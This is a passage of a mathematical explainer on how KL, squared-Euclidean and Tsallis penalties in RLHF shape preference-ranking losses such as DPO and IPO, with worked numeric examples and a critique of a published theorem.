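# How the choice of regulariser in RLHF shapes the preference-ranking loss: KL, squared-Euclidean and Tsallis penalties

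## What do the penalty and the ranking loss each do in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT and Claude among the models aligned this way.

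RLHF uses a ranking loss to make the training signal agree with the preferences people expressed, and a penalty, or regulariser, to keep the new model close to the one from which fine-tuning started. The original form of RLHF applies them in different stages of training. Newer methods, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), combine them in a single formula, which makes it easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

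Researchers call the language model a policy and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### From preference pairs to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on examples of good answers. The resulting model then generates two responses to each prompt, and a human labeller chooses between them. Each comparison is recorded as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

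A choice between two responses gives an order, but reinforcement learning needs a number to maximise. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the two rewards as follows:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

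Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The function $\sigma$, which turns a reward difference into a probability, is called the link function. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference. The model also can't represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices.

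Developers then train a separate network, the reward model, to give the observed choices as high a probability as possible. This amounts to minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}\big),$$

which is the logistic loss of the reward difference. At this stage there is no new policy yet, and nothing to hold close to anything. The logistic shape comes entirely from the Bradley-Terry assumption about how people choose.

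### The penalised objective

The penalty enters in the last stage, when developers train the policy against the reward model. For a general divergence $D$ (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), the RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

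The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model from the first round of fine-tuning, and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Without the penalty, the objective would be linear in the policy's probabilities, and the best policy would give all its probability to whichever response had the highest reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that produces very different responses may get high rewards for poor answers. The penalty also keeps the policy's responses varied. In practice, developers have usually subtracted $\beta\,(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from each response's reward and maximised the result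 with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. This corresponds to choosing the Kullback-Leibler divergence as $D$.

### Three ways to measure distance from the reference

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Fine-tuning moves 0.1 of probability from A to C, so the new policy gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

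The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio under the new policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here it equals $0.4 \ln 0.8 + 0.4 \ln 1 + 0.2 \ln 2$, or about 0.049. (Papers on preference learning often call this direction "reverse KL", to distinguish it from the divergence with the two policies swapped.)

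To see the effect of $\beta$ in the same example, let C have reward 1 and the other two responses reward 0. With $\beta = 1$, the reference policy scores 0.10 on the RLHF objective and the shifted policy 0.15, while a policy that always answers C scores $1 - \ln 10$, about −1.30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for always answering C shrinks to 0.23, so that policy scores 0.77, well above the other two.

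An f-divergence generalises KL. It applies a convex function $f$, with $f(1) = 0$, to the ratio of the two policies and averages the result under the reference:

$$D_f(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives KL. Other choices give other familiar measures, such as the squared Hellinger distance, with $f(t) = (\sqrt{t} - 1)^2$, and total variation, with $f(t) = \tfrac12 |t - 1|$. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), a paper on the links between DPO and supervised fine-tuning, tabulates several such measures with the training targets they produce.

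A Bregman divergence starts instead from a strictly convex function $\psi$ of the whole distribution. It draws the tangent to $\psi$ at the reference policy and measures how far $\psi$ has risen above that tangent at the new policy:

$$B_\psi(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \psi(\pi) - \psi(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \big\langle \nabla \psi(\pi_{\text{ref}}),\, \pi - \pi_{\text{ref}} \big\rangle.$$

One choice of $\psi$ is $\psi(\pi) = \tfrac12 \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2$, half the squared length of the probability vector. In the example, $\psi$ is 0.18 at the new policy and 0.21 at the reference, and the tangent term is −0.04, so the divergence is $0.18 - 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.01$. This is half the squared Euclidean distance between the two policies. If $\psi$ is instead $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the negative of Shannon entropy, the same formula gives KL, so KL belongs to both families.

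Another shift of the same size moves the 0.1 from A to B instead of to C.

| Divergence from the reference | 0.1 moves from A to B | 0.1 moves from A to C |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Half squared Euclidean | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The KL and Hellinger penalties are about twice as large for the move to C, because C was rare under the reference and its probability has doubled. Half the squared Euclidean distance depends only on how much probability moved, so it is the same for both moves. Total variation is also the same for both moves here, even though it is an f-divergence.

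### The ranking error and its convex stand-in

The ranking loss, unlike the penalty, trains the model to put pairs of responses in the right order. The natural measure of failure is the 0-1 ranking error, which is 1 if the model scores the rejected response above the preferred one and 0 otherwise. Its average over pairs is the share of pairs in the wrong order.

Developers don't train on this error directly because it is flat almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow, and it jumps when two scores cross. They instead minimise a surrogate ranking loss, a smoother function of the difference between the two scores. The standard example is the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, falls towards zero as $u$ increases, and rises almost linearly as $u$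 becomes more negative. It is convex in $u$, so it has no false minima as a function of the score difference, but it remains non-convex in the weights of a neural network.

A low surrogate loss does not always mean a low ranking error. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) shows this with a single pair of responses so similar, such as near-synonyms, that every scoring function available to the model gives them almost the same score. If the scores can differ by at most 0.001, the logistic loss at that difference is 0.6926 when the pair is in the right order and 0.6936 when it is in the wrong order, while the ranking error goes from 0 to 1. A model can therefore come within 0.001 of the best achievable surrogate loss and still rank the pair incorrectly. The paper's theorem generalises this case. If every available scoring function must score some pair this closely, there is no general guarantee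 that a small surrogate loss means a small ranking error.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how often real preference data contain such pairs. Mohri and Zhong also prove that, for finite datasets, driving the DPO loss to zero removes the ranking error if the labels contain no noise or contradictions and the model can order every pair correctly and scale up its raw output scores without limit. For the general case, they propose a loss that requires a minimum gap between the two scores.

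### Two choices, and a table that joins them

Anyone who designs a direct preference loss has two decisions to make. The choice of penalty sets the score function $h$, which converts the probability of a response into a score. For a Bregman penalty, Mohri and Zhong define it as the change in the gradient of $\psi$ between the reference policy and the new one:

$$h(y) = \nabla\psi(\pi)_y - \nabla\psi(\pi_{\text{ref}})_y.$$

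With KL, the score $h$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and with half squared Euclidean distance it is the difference $\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}}$. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, $\beta h$ equals the reward up to a constant shared by all responses to the prompt, if the optimal policy gives every response positive probability. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) contains the matching result for f-divergences, with $f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score. That result requires, among other conditions, that $f'$ be invertible, which rules out total variation.

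The other decision is the outer loss $\Phi$, which determines how heavily to punish a given margin. The margin $u$ is $\beta$ times the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. Suppose, in the three-response example, that a labeller preferred C to A, that the new policy is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and that $\beta = 1$. Any of three common outer losses will accept the margin from either penalty:

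| Penalty | Margin $u$ | Logistic, $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | Hinge, $\max(0, 1-u)$ | Squared, $(u-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.916 | 0.336 | 0.084 | 0.007 |
| Half squared Euclidean | 0.200 | 0.598 | 0.800 | 0.640 |

Moving down a column changes how the policy is scored, and moving along a row changes the loss assigned to a given score. The outer losses differ most clearly on pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. At $u = 3$ the hinge loss is zero and the logistic loss is 0.05, but the squared loss is 4, because it grows as the margin moves away from its target in either direction.

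A table in *Mind the Gap*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, joins the two decisions. It gives each regulariser one loss and one method:

| Regulariser $\psi$ | Divergence | Surrogate $\Phi(u)$ | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | Kullback-Leibler | $\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$ | DPO |
| Squared $L_2$ norm | Squared Euclidean | $(u - \beta/2)^2$ | IPO |
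| Tsallis entropy | Tsallis divergence | $\Phi_q(u)$, with the label "Sparsemax" | Sparse-DPO |

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues published in 2024, uses a squared loss where DPO uses a logistic one. Tsallis entropy is a family of entropies with an adjustable index $q$, and it includes Shannon entropy as a special case. Sparsemax turns scores into probabilities and, unlike the usual softmax, can set some probabilities to exactly zero.

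"Shannon entropy" in the table has to mean negative Shannon entropy, since $\psi$ must be convex. In the DPO row, $\beta$ is inside the loss, so $u$ is the difference in scores before multiplication by $\beta$. The Tsallis row lists a loss, $\Phi_q$, but doesn't give its formula. For Sparse-DPO, it cites a 2016 paper by Martins and Astudillo, published seven years before DPO.

Mohri and Zhong's theorem introduces $\Phi$ through a separate assumption about preferences, and they state in a remark after it that IPO keeps the logarithmic score of the KL penalty. This conflicts with a literal reading of how they introduce the table before the theorem, where they write that the regulariser "induces a specific surrogate function" once the penalised problem becomes a ranking loss. Taken literally, that would mean that choosing the penalty also determines the loss, and that a squared-Euclidean penalty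 leads to IPO just as KL leads to DPO.

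## How does a KL penalty become the DPO loss?

Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective with a KL penalty and derive a formula for the best policy under any reward function. They then rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, and substitute that expression into the loss normally used to train a reward model. The result is the DPO loss, which trains the policy without either a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

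### The best policy for a given reward

Each prompt can be treated separately, so the formulas below leave out $x$. With a KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The two sums then become one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

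This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term of $J$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled to sum to one.

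Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 2, 1 and 0, and let $\beta = 1$.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Reward | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r}$ | 3.695 | 0.815 | 0.200 | $Z$ = 4.710 |
| Optimal probability $\pi^*$ | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1 |
| Log-ratio $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.450 | −0.550 | −1.550 | |

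The optimal policy scores $\log Z = 1.55$ on the objective. The reference policy scores 1.30, and a policy that always answers A scores 1.31, because the penalty cancels nearly all of the reward it gains over the reference. A stronger penalty keeps the best policy closer to the reference. At $\beta = 2$ the best policy is (0.662, 0.241, 0.097), and at $\beta = 0.5$ it is (0.919, 0.075, 0.007).

Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to earlier work. It is hard to use directly because $Z$ is a sum over every response the model could give. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum exactly, and estimating it takes a lot of computation.

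### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.550, and adding it to the three log-ratios returns the rewards 2, 1 and 0. The unknown $Z$ is still in the formula, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels:

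$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

For A and B the right-hand side is $0.450 - (-0.550) = 1$, exactly the gap between their rewards.

The last step replaces the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network. Substituting the difference into the logistic loss for reward models gives the DPO loss, averaged over the recorded comparisons:

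$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{-u}\big)\big], \qquad u = \beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Here $u$ is the margin, and $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio score of the policy being trained. The loss has no separate KL term. Liu and colleagues describe the constraint as entering implicitly, through the reference model. The logistic function comes from the reward-model loss, and the penalty supplies only the log-ratios inside it.

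The same cancellation works when labellers rank more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the loss for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings and also depends only on reward differences.

### What training on the loss does

At the start of training the policy usually equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, or 0.693. At the optimal policy in the example, the margin between A and B is 1, and the loss on a comparison that A won is $\log(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.313.

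That loss is positive because, under Bradley-Terry, labellers don't always choose the response with the higher reward. With a reward gap of 1, they choose A over B 73% of the time and B over A the other 27%. When B wins, the loss at the optimal policy is 1.313. The average over both outcomes is 0.582, and no other margin gives a lower average. A margin of 2, for instance, would reduce the loss when A wins to 0.127 but raise the average to 0.665.

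The gradient of the loss leads to the same balance. For each comparison, a training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. The weight is largest when the policy has the pair in the wrong order. At the optimum in the example, each win for A pushes the margin up with weight 0.269 and each win for B pushes it down with weight 0.731. Since A wins 73.1% of the comparisons and B wins 26.9%, the pushes cancel. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method without this weighting and found that it could make the model degenerate.

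The margins for all pairs are enough to recover the policy, because the probabilities must also sum to one. But the comparisons must link all the responses. If labellers compared A with B but never compared C with anything, the loss would fix the ratio of A's probability to B's but would not determine C's probability.

### Whether the log-ratio can express every reward

Rafailov and colleagues prove that using a policy to represent a reward doesn't limit which rewards the method can learn, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference gives every response a probability above zero. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. In the example, adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies $Z$ by $e^5$ but leaves the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged.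 Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member that equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy, the one for which $Z = 1$. In the example, the values of that member are the log-ratios in the last row of the table.

The proof allows the policy to be any distribution over responses, but a real network can represent only some distributions, and training may not find the best of them. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO optimises the objective by fine-tuning GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier both to generate the preference pairs and to measure the true reward. Across 22 training runs covering several methods and settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. Since DPO and PPO share an objective,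 the difference has to come from how well each one optimises it. This is good evidence that the derivation leads to a usable training method, but the experiment used one simple task, a small model, and preferences from a classifier instead of people.

### The general recipe

Very little of this argument depends on KL. Suppose a policy is optimal for some penalty $D$ and gives every response a probability above zero. Moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another then can't improve the objective, so the net benefit of extra probability must be the same for every response. That benefit is the reward minus $\beta$ times the rate at which the penalty grows. Writing $\lambda(x)$ for the shared value gives

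$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h(y) + \lambda(x), \qquad h(y) = \frac{\partial D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)}.$$

The derivative $h$ is the score function, and we can absorb any part of it that is the same for all responses into $\lambda(x)$. As stated earlier, the score is the change in the gradient of $\psi$ for a Bregman divergence and $f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for an f-divergence. $\lambda(x)$ cancels between the two responses in a pair, just as $\beta \log Z$ did.

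| Penalty | Family | Score $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Both | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
| Forward KL | f-divergence | $-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ |
| Jensen-Shannon | f-divergence | $\log\big(2\pi/(\pi + \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$ |
| Half squared Euclidean | Bregman | $\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}}$ |

Forward KL is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, and Jensen-Shannon compares each policy with the average of the two. The scores for both come from *Beyond Reverse KL*.

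We can apply the same recipe to the same three responses with forward KL. Setting $r = -\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi + \lambda$ and solving for the policy gives $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda - r)$, and the probabilities sum to one when $\lambda$ is about 2.671. The optimal policy is then (0.746, 0.180, 0.075), compared with (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) under KL, so the least-rewarded response, C, keeps considerably more of its original probability. The new penalty also changes the scoring formula to $-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which gives scores of −0.671, −1.671 and −2.671. The gaps between the scores again equal the gaps between the rewards, so if people's choices follow Bradley-Terry, the outer loss is still logistic and its value when A beats B is still 0.313.

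The constant $\lambda$ needs some care. *Beyond Reverse KL* first writes the optimum for a general f-divergence by analogy with KL, as $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot (f')^{-1}(r/\beta)$ divided by a normalising constant $Z$. Solving this for the reward leaves $Z$ inside $f'$, where it cancels for KL but not for other divergences. The paper then goes back to the constraints and finds that the normalisation can enter as a shift in the reward:

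$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

Only the second form is correct in general. The two agree for KL because the inverse of a logarithm is an exponential, and subtracting a constant in an exponent is the same as dividing by a factor outside it. In the forward KL example, the first form fails for response C, whose reward is 0, because no ratio $t$ satisfies $-1/t = 0$.

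### Why KL belongs to both families

Differentiating KL as an f-divergence or as a Bregman divergence gives the same score up to a constant, which cancels in every margin. As an f-divergence, KL has $f(t) = t \log t$, so $f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + 1$. As a Bregman divergence, it comes from negative entropy, whose gradient is $\log \pi + 1$, as *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) sets out in its derivation of KL. Subtracting the gradient at the reference removes the 1 and leaves $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

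Up to a constant multiple, KL is the only divergence between probability distributions that belongs to both families. *Information Measures* (2014) proves this for any number of outcomes, whereas earlier proofs needed at least three. The multiple makes no difference in RLHF because $\beta$ can absorb it. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) credits the uniqueness result to Amari (2009) and adds that a wider group, the α-divergences, belongs to both families when the weights needn't sum to one.

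The logarithm arises because KL is both an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence, at least when each response's score depends only on its own two probabilities. The score of an f-divergence depends only on the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the score of a Bregman divergence is some function of $\pi$ minus the same function of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A score with both properties must turn ratios into differences, so if it is continuous, it must be a multiple of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

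Doubling a response's probability adds the same amount to its score whether the response was common or rare, because the score depends on the ratio. Since the score is a difference of logarithms, developers can compute it by summing the tokens' log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues' published code needs only four numbers for each comparison, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the two models.

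The difference form also lets us tie a policy to two reference models at once. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) does this for a method that trains a model to prefer human-written answers to answers from its own earlier versions. It adds KL penalties for distance from the previous version and from the original base model, with weights $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. Up to a constant, their weighted sum equals a single KL penalty with a reference proportional to $\pi_{\text{prev}}^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{base}}^{1-\alpha}$. The normalising constant of this combined reference is the same for all responses, so it cancels from the DPO loss. However, the constant makes it harder to generate text from the combined reference, because it doesn't split into separate factors for each token.

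The two families agree at KL, but *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* points out that an f-divergence and a Bregman divergence built from the same function generally differ. For example, $(t-1)^2$ used as $f$ gives the chi-squared divergence, with score $2(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)$. Summed over responses and used as $\psi$, it gives squared Euclidean distance, with score $2(\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}})$. If a response's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the first score is 2 and the second is 0.002. A result about one penalty therefore can't be carried over to the other, even though both are quadratic.

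### Mohri and Zhong's general theorem

For Bregman penalties, Mohri and Zhong turn the recipe into a formal equivalence, Theorem 8.3 of their paper. It concerns the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises the RLHF objective with a Bregman penalty generated by a strictly convex $\psi$. The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \exp\!\big(-\Phi(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big)$$

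for a convex outer loss $\Phi$. Under that assumption, it states that $\pi^*$ also minimises the ranking loss

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Phi\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big].$$

The proof follows the derivation of DPO. Mohri and Zhong maximise the objective for each prompt, using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(x)$ to make the probabilities sum to one, and obtain $r = \beta h + \lambda(x)$. They assume that each observed choice has probability $\exp(-\Phi)$, with $\Phi$ evaluated at the reward difference, so its negative log-likelihood is $\Phi$. Writing the rewards in terms of the scores $h$ cancels $\lambda(x)$ in the difference and gives the ranking loss.

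With the logistic loss, $\exp(-\Phi(u))$ equals $\sigma(u)$. The preference assumption is then the Bradley-Terry model, and choosing KL as the penalty gives DPO. For any other outer loss, the theorem assumes that people choose according to a different formula, and some choices of $\Phi$ don't define valid probabilities. The proof doesn't derive $\Phi$ from $\psi$, so the theorem doesn't support the literal reading of Mohri and Zhong's table.

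The proof also leaves out a constraint. Probabilities can't be negative, but the Lagrangian requires only that they sum to one. The corresponding proof in *Beyond Reverse KL* includes an extra multiplier $\alpha(y) \ge 0$ for each response, which changes the formula for the reward to

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h(y) + \lambda(x) - \alpha(y).$$

The multiplier is zero for every response that has positive probability under the optimal policy. It can be positive for a response with zero probability, and it doesn't cancel within a pair because it varies between responses. The equivalence therefore needs an interior solution, meaning an optimal policy that gives every response positive probability.

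KL guarantees an interior solution as long as the rewards are finite and the reference gives every response a positive probability. Its score, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, falls without limit as $\pi$ approaches zero, so giving a little probability to an excluded response always improves the objective. If C's reward in the example were −10 instead of 0, the optimal policy would still choose C about twice in a million responses. *Beyond Reverse KL* ensures the same property for f-divergences by requiring that $f'$ be undefined at zero, a condition that forward KL and Jensen-Shannon meet and chi-squared does not. Theorem 8.3 requires only that $\psi$ be strictly convex. Half the squared Euclidean norm meets that requirement, but its score stays finite at zero, so the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability.

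## What loss does a squared-Euclidean penalty give, and when does the derivation fail?

A squared-Euclidean penalty gives a loss with the same logistic shape as DPO's, but the score inside it is the difference between two probabilities instead of the logarithm of their ratio. The derivation is guaranteed to work only if the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability, which can happen when a model chooses among a few options but practically never happens when it writes whole texts.

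### The loss on probability differences

Substituting the squared-Euclidean score, $h(y) = \pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, into the logistic loss for reward models gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{-u})\big], \qquad u = \beta\Big[\big(\pi_\theta(y_w) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \big(\pi_\theta(y_l) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The outer loss is still logistic because the Bradley-Terry assumption hasn't changed. IPO's squared loss, which Mohri and Zhong's table lists beside this penalty, doesn't follow from the derivation.

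For an interior solution, we can find the shared constant $\lambda$ by adding up the equation $r = \beta(\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda$ over all the responses. Both policies sum to one, so the differences cancel, and $\lambda$ equals the plain average of the rewards, $\bar r$. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{\beta}.$$

The amount of probability a response gains or loses therefore depends on its reward, not on how likely it was before. With $\beta = 10$, a response whose reward is 1 above the average gains 0.1. If it started at 0.5 it rises to 0.6, and if it started at 0.001 it rises to 0.101, about a hundred times its original probability. A KL penalty would multiply both starting probabilities by the same factor.

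### The optimal policy is a projection

This formula can produce negative numbers, so it doesn't always describe a policy. To find the optimum in every case, we can complete the square in the RLHF objective:

$$\sum_y \pi(y) r(y) - \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_y \big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2 = -\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_y \big(\pi(y) - z(y)\big)^2 + \text{const}, \qquad z(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta}.$$

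The best policy is the probability distribution closest to the vector $z$. Mathematicians call the set of all distributions over the responses the simplex, and the closest point in it the projection of $z$ onto the simplex. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, named this projection sparsemax and proposed it as an alternative to softmax for classifiers and attention mechanisms. It has the form

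$$\pi^*(y) = \max\big(0,\; z(y) - \tau\big),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

Martins and Astudillo also give a procedure for finding $\tau$. It sorts the entries of $z$ from largest to smallest, $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and finds the largest $k$ for which $1 + k z_{(k)} > \sum_{j \le k} z_{(j)}$. The threshold is then $\tau = \left(\sum_{j \le k} z_{(j)} - 1\right)/k$. The $k$ responses with the largest entries keep a positive probability, and the others get zero. The KL solution has a similar structure, with softmax applied to $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$, but softmax never returns an exact zero.

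The three responses from the derivation of DPO, A, B and C, have reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards (2, 1, 0). With $\beta = 10$, $z$ is (0.7, 0.4, 0.2). All three responses keep positive probability because $1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ exceeds the sum of $z$, 1.3. The threshold is 0.1, so the optimal policy is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Subtracting the reference probabilities gives scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which become 1, 0 and −1 when multiplied by $\beta$. The gaps are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. These match the reward gaps, so at this penalty strength the derivation works as well as it does for KL.

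If two responses both start at probability 0.5, the squared-Euclidean penalty gives the better one probability $\tfrac12 + g/(2\beta)$, where $g$ is the gap between their rewards. This probability rises linearly until it reaches 1 at $g = \beta$. For larger gaps it stays at 1, and the worse response has probability zero. Martins and Astudillo describe this function as a "hard" version of the sigmoid. Under KL, the better response would have probability $\sigma(g/\beta)$, which is 73% at $g = \beta$ and stays below 100% however large the gap.

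### When a response reaches zero

With $\beta = 4$, $z$ is (1, 0.55, 0.2). The test for keeping three responses now fails, because 1.6 is less than the sum of the entries of $z$, 1.75. Only A and B are kept, the threshold is 0.275, and the optimal policy is (0.725, 0.275, 0). The scores, multiplied by $\beta$, are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.8. The gap between A and B is still 1, but the gap between A and C is 1.7 instead of 2, and the gap between B and C is 0.7 instead of 1.

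The missing 0.3 is the multiplier $\alpha(y)$ from the constraint that probabilities can't be negative. With that multiplier included, the reward is $\beta(\pi^* - \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda - \alpha$. For a response with zero probability, $\alpha(y)$ can be zero or any positive number, so the equation becomes an inequality:

$$r(y) \le \lambda - \beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

In the example, the equation for A gives $\lambda = 1.1$, so the policy implies only that C's reward is at most $1.1 - 0.8 = 0.3$. A reward of 0.3, 0 or −100 for C would give the same optimal policy. Martins and Astudillo's formula for the derivative of sparsemax gives the same result locally. The derivative is zero for any entry below the threshold, so a small change in C's reward does not change the policy.

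C's actual reward is 0, so its multiplier is 0.3. This is also the rate at which the objective would fall if we moved a tiny amount of probability from A to C. When we subtract the equations for A and C, $\lambda$ cancels as before but the 0.3 remains, and a loss built from the scores alone omits it.

The errors grow as the penalty weakens:

| $\beta$ | Optimal policy | A–B gap from scores | A–C gap from scores | B–C gap from scores |
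|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (0.700, 0.300, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.725, 0.275, 0) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
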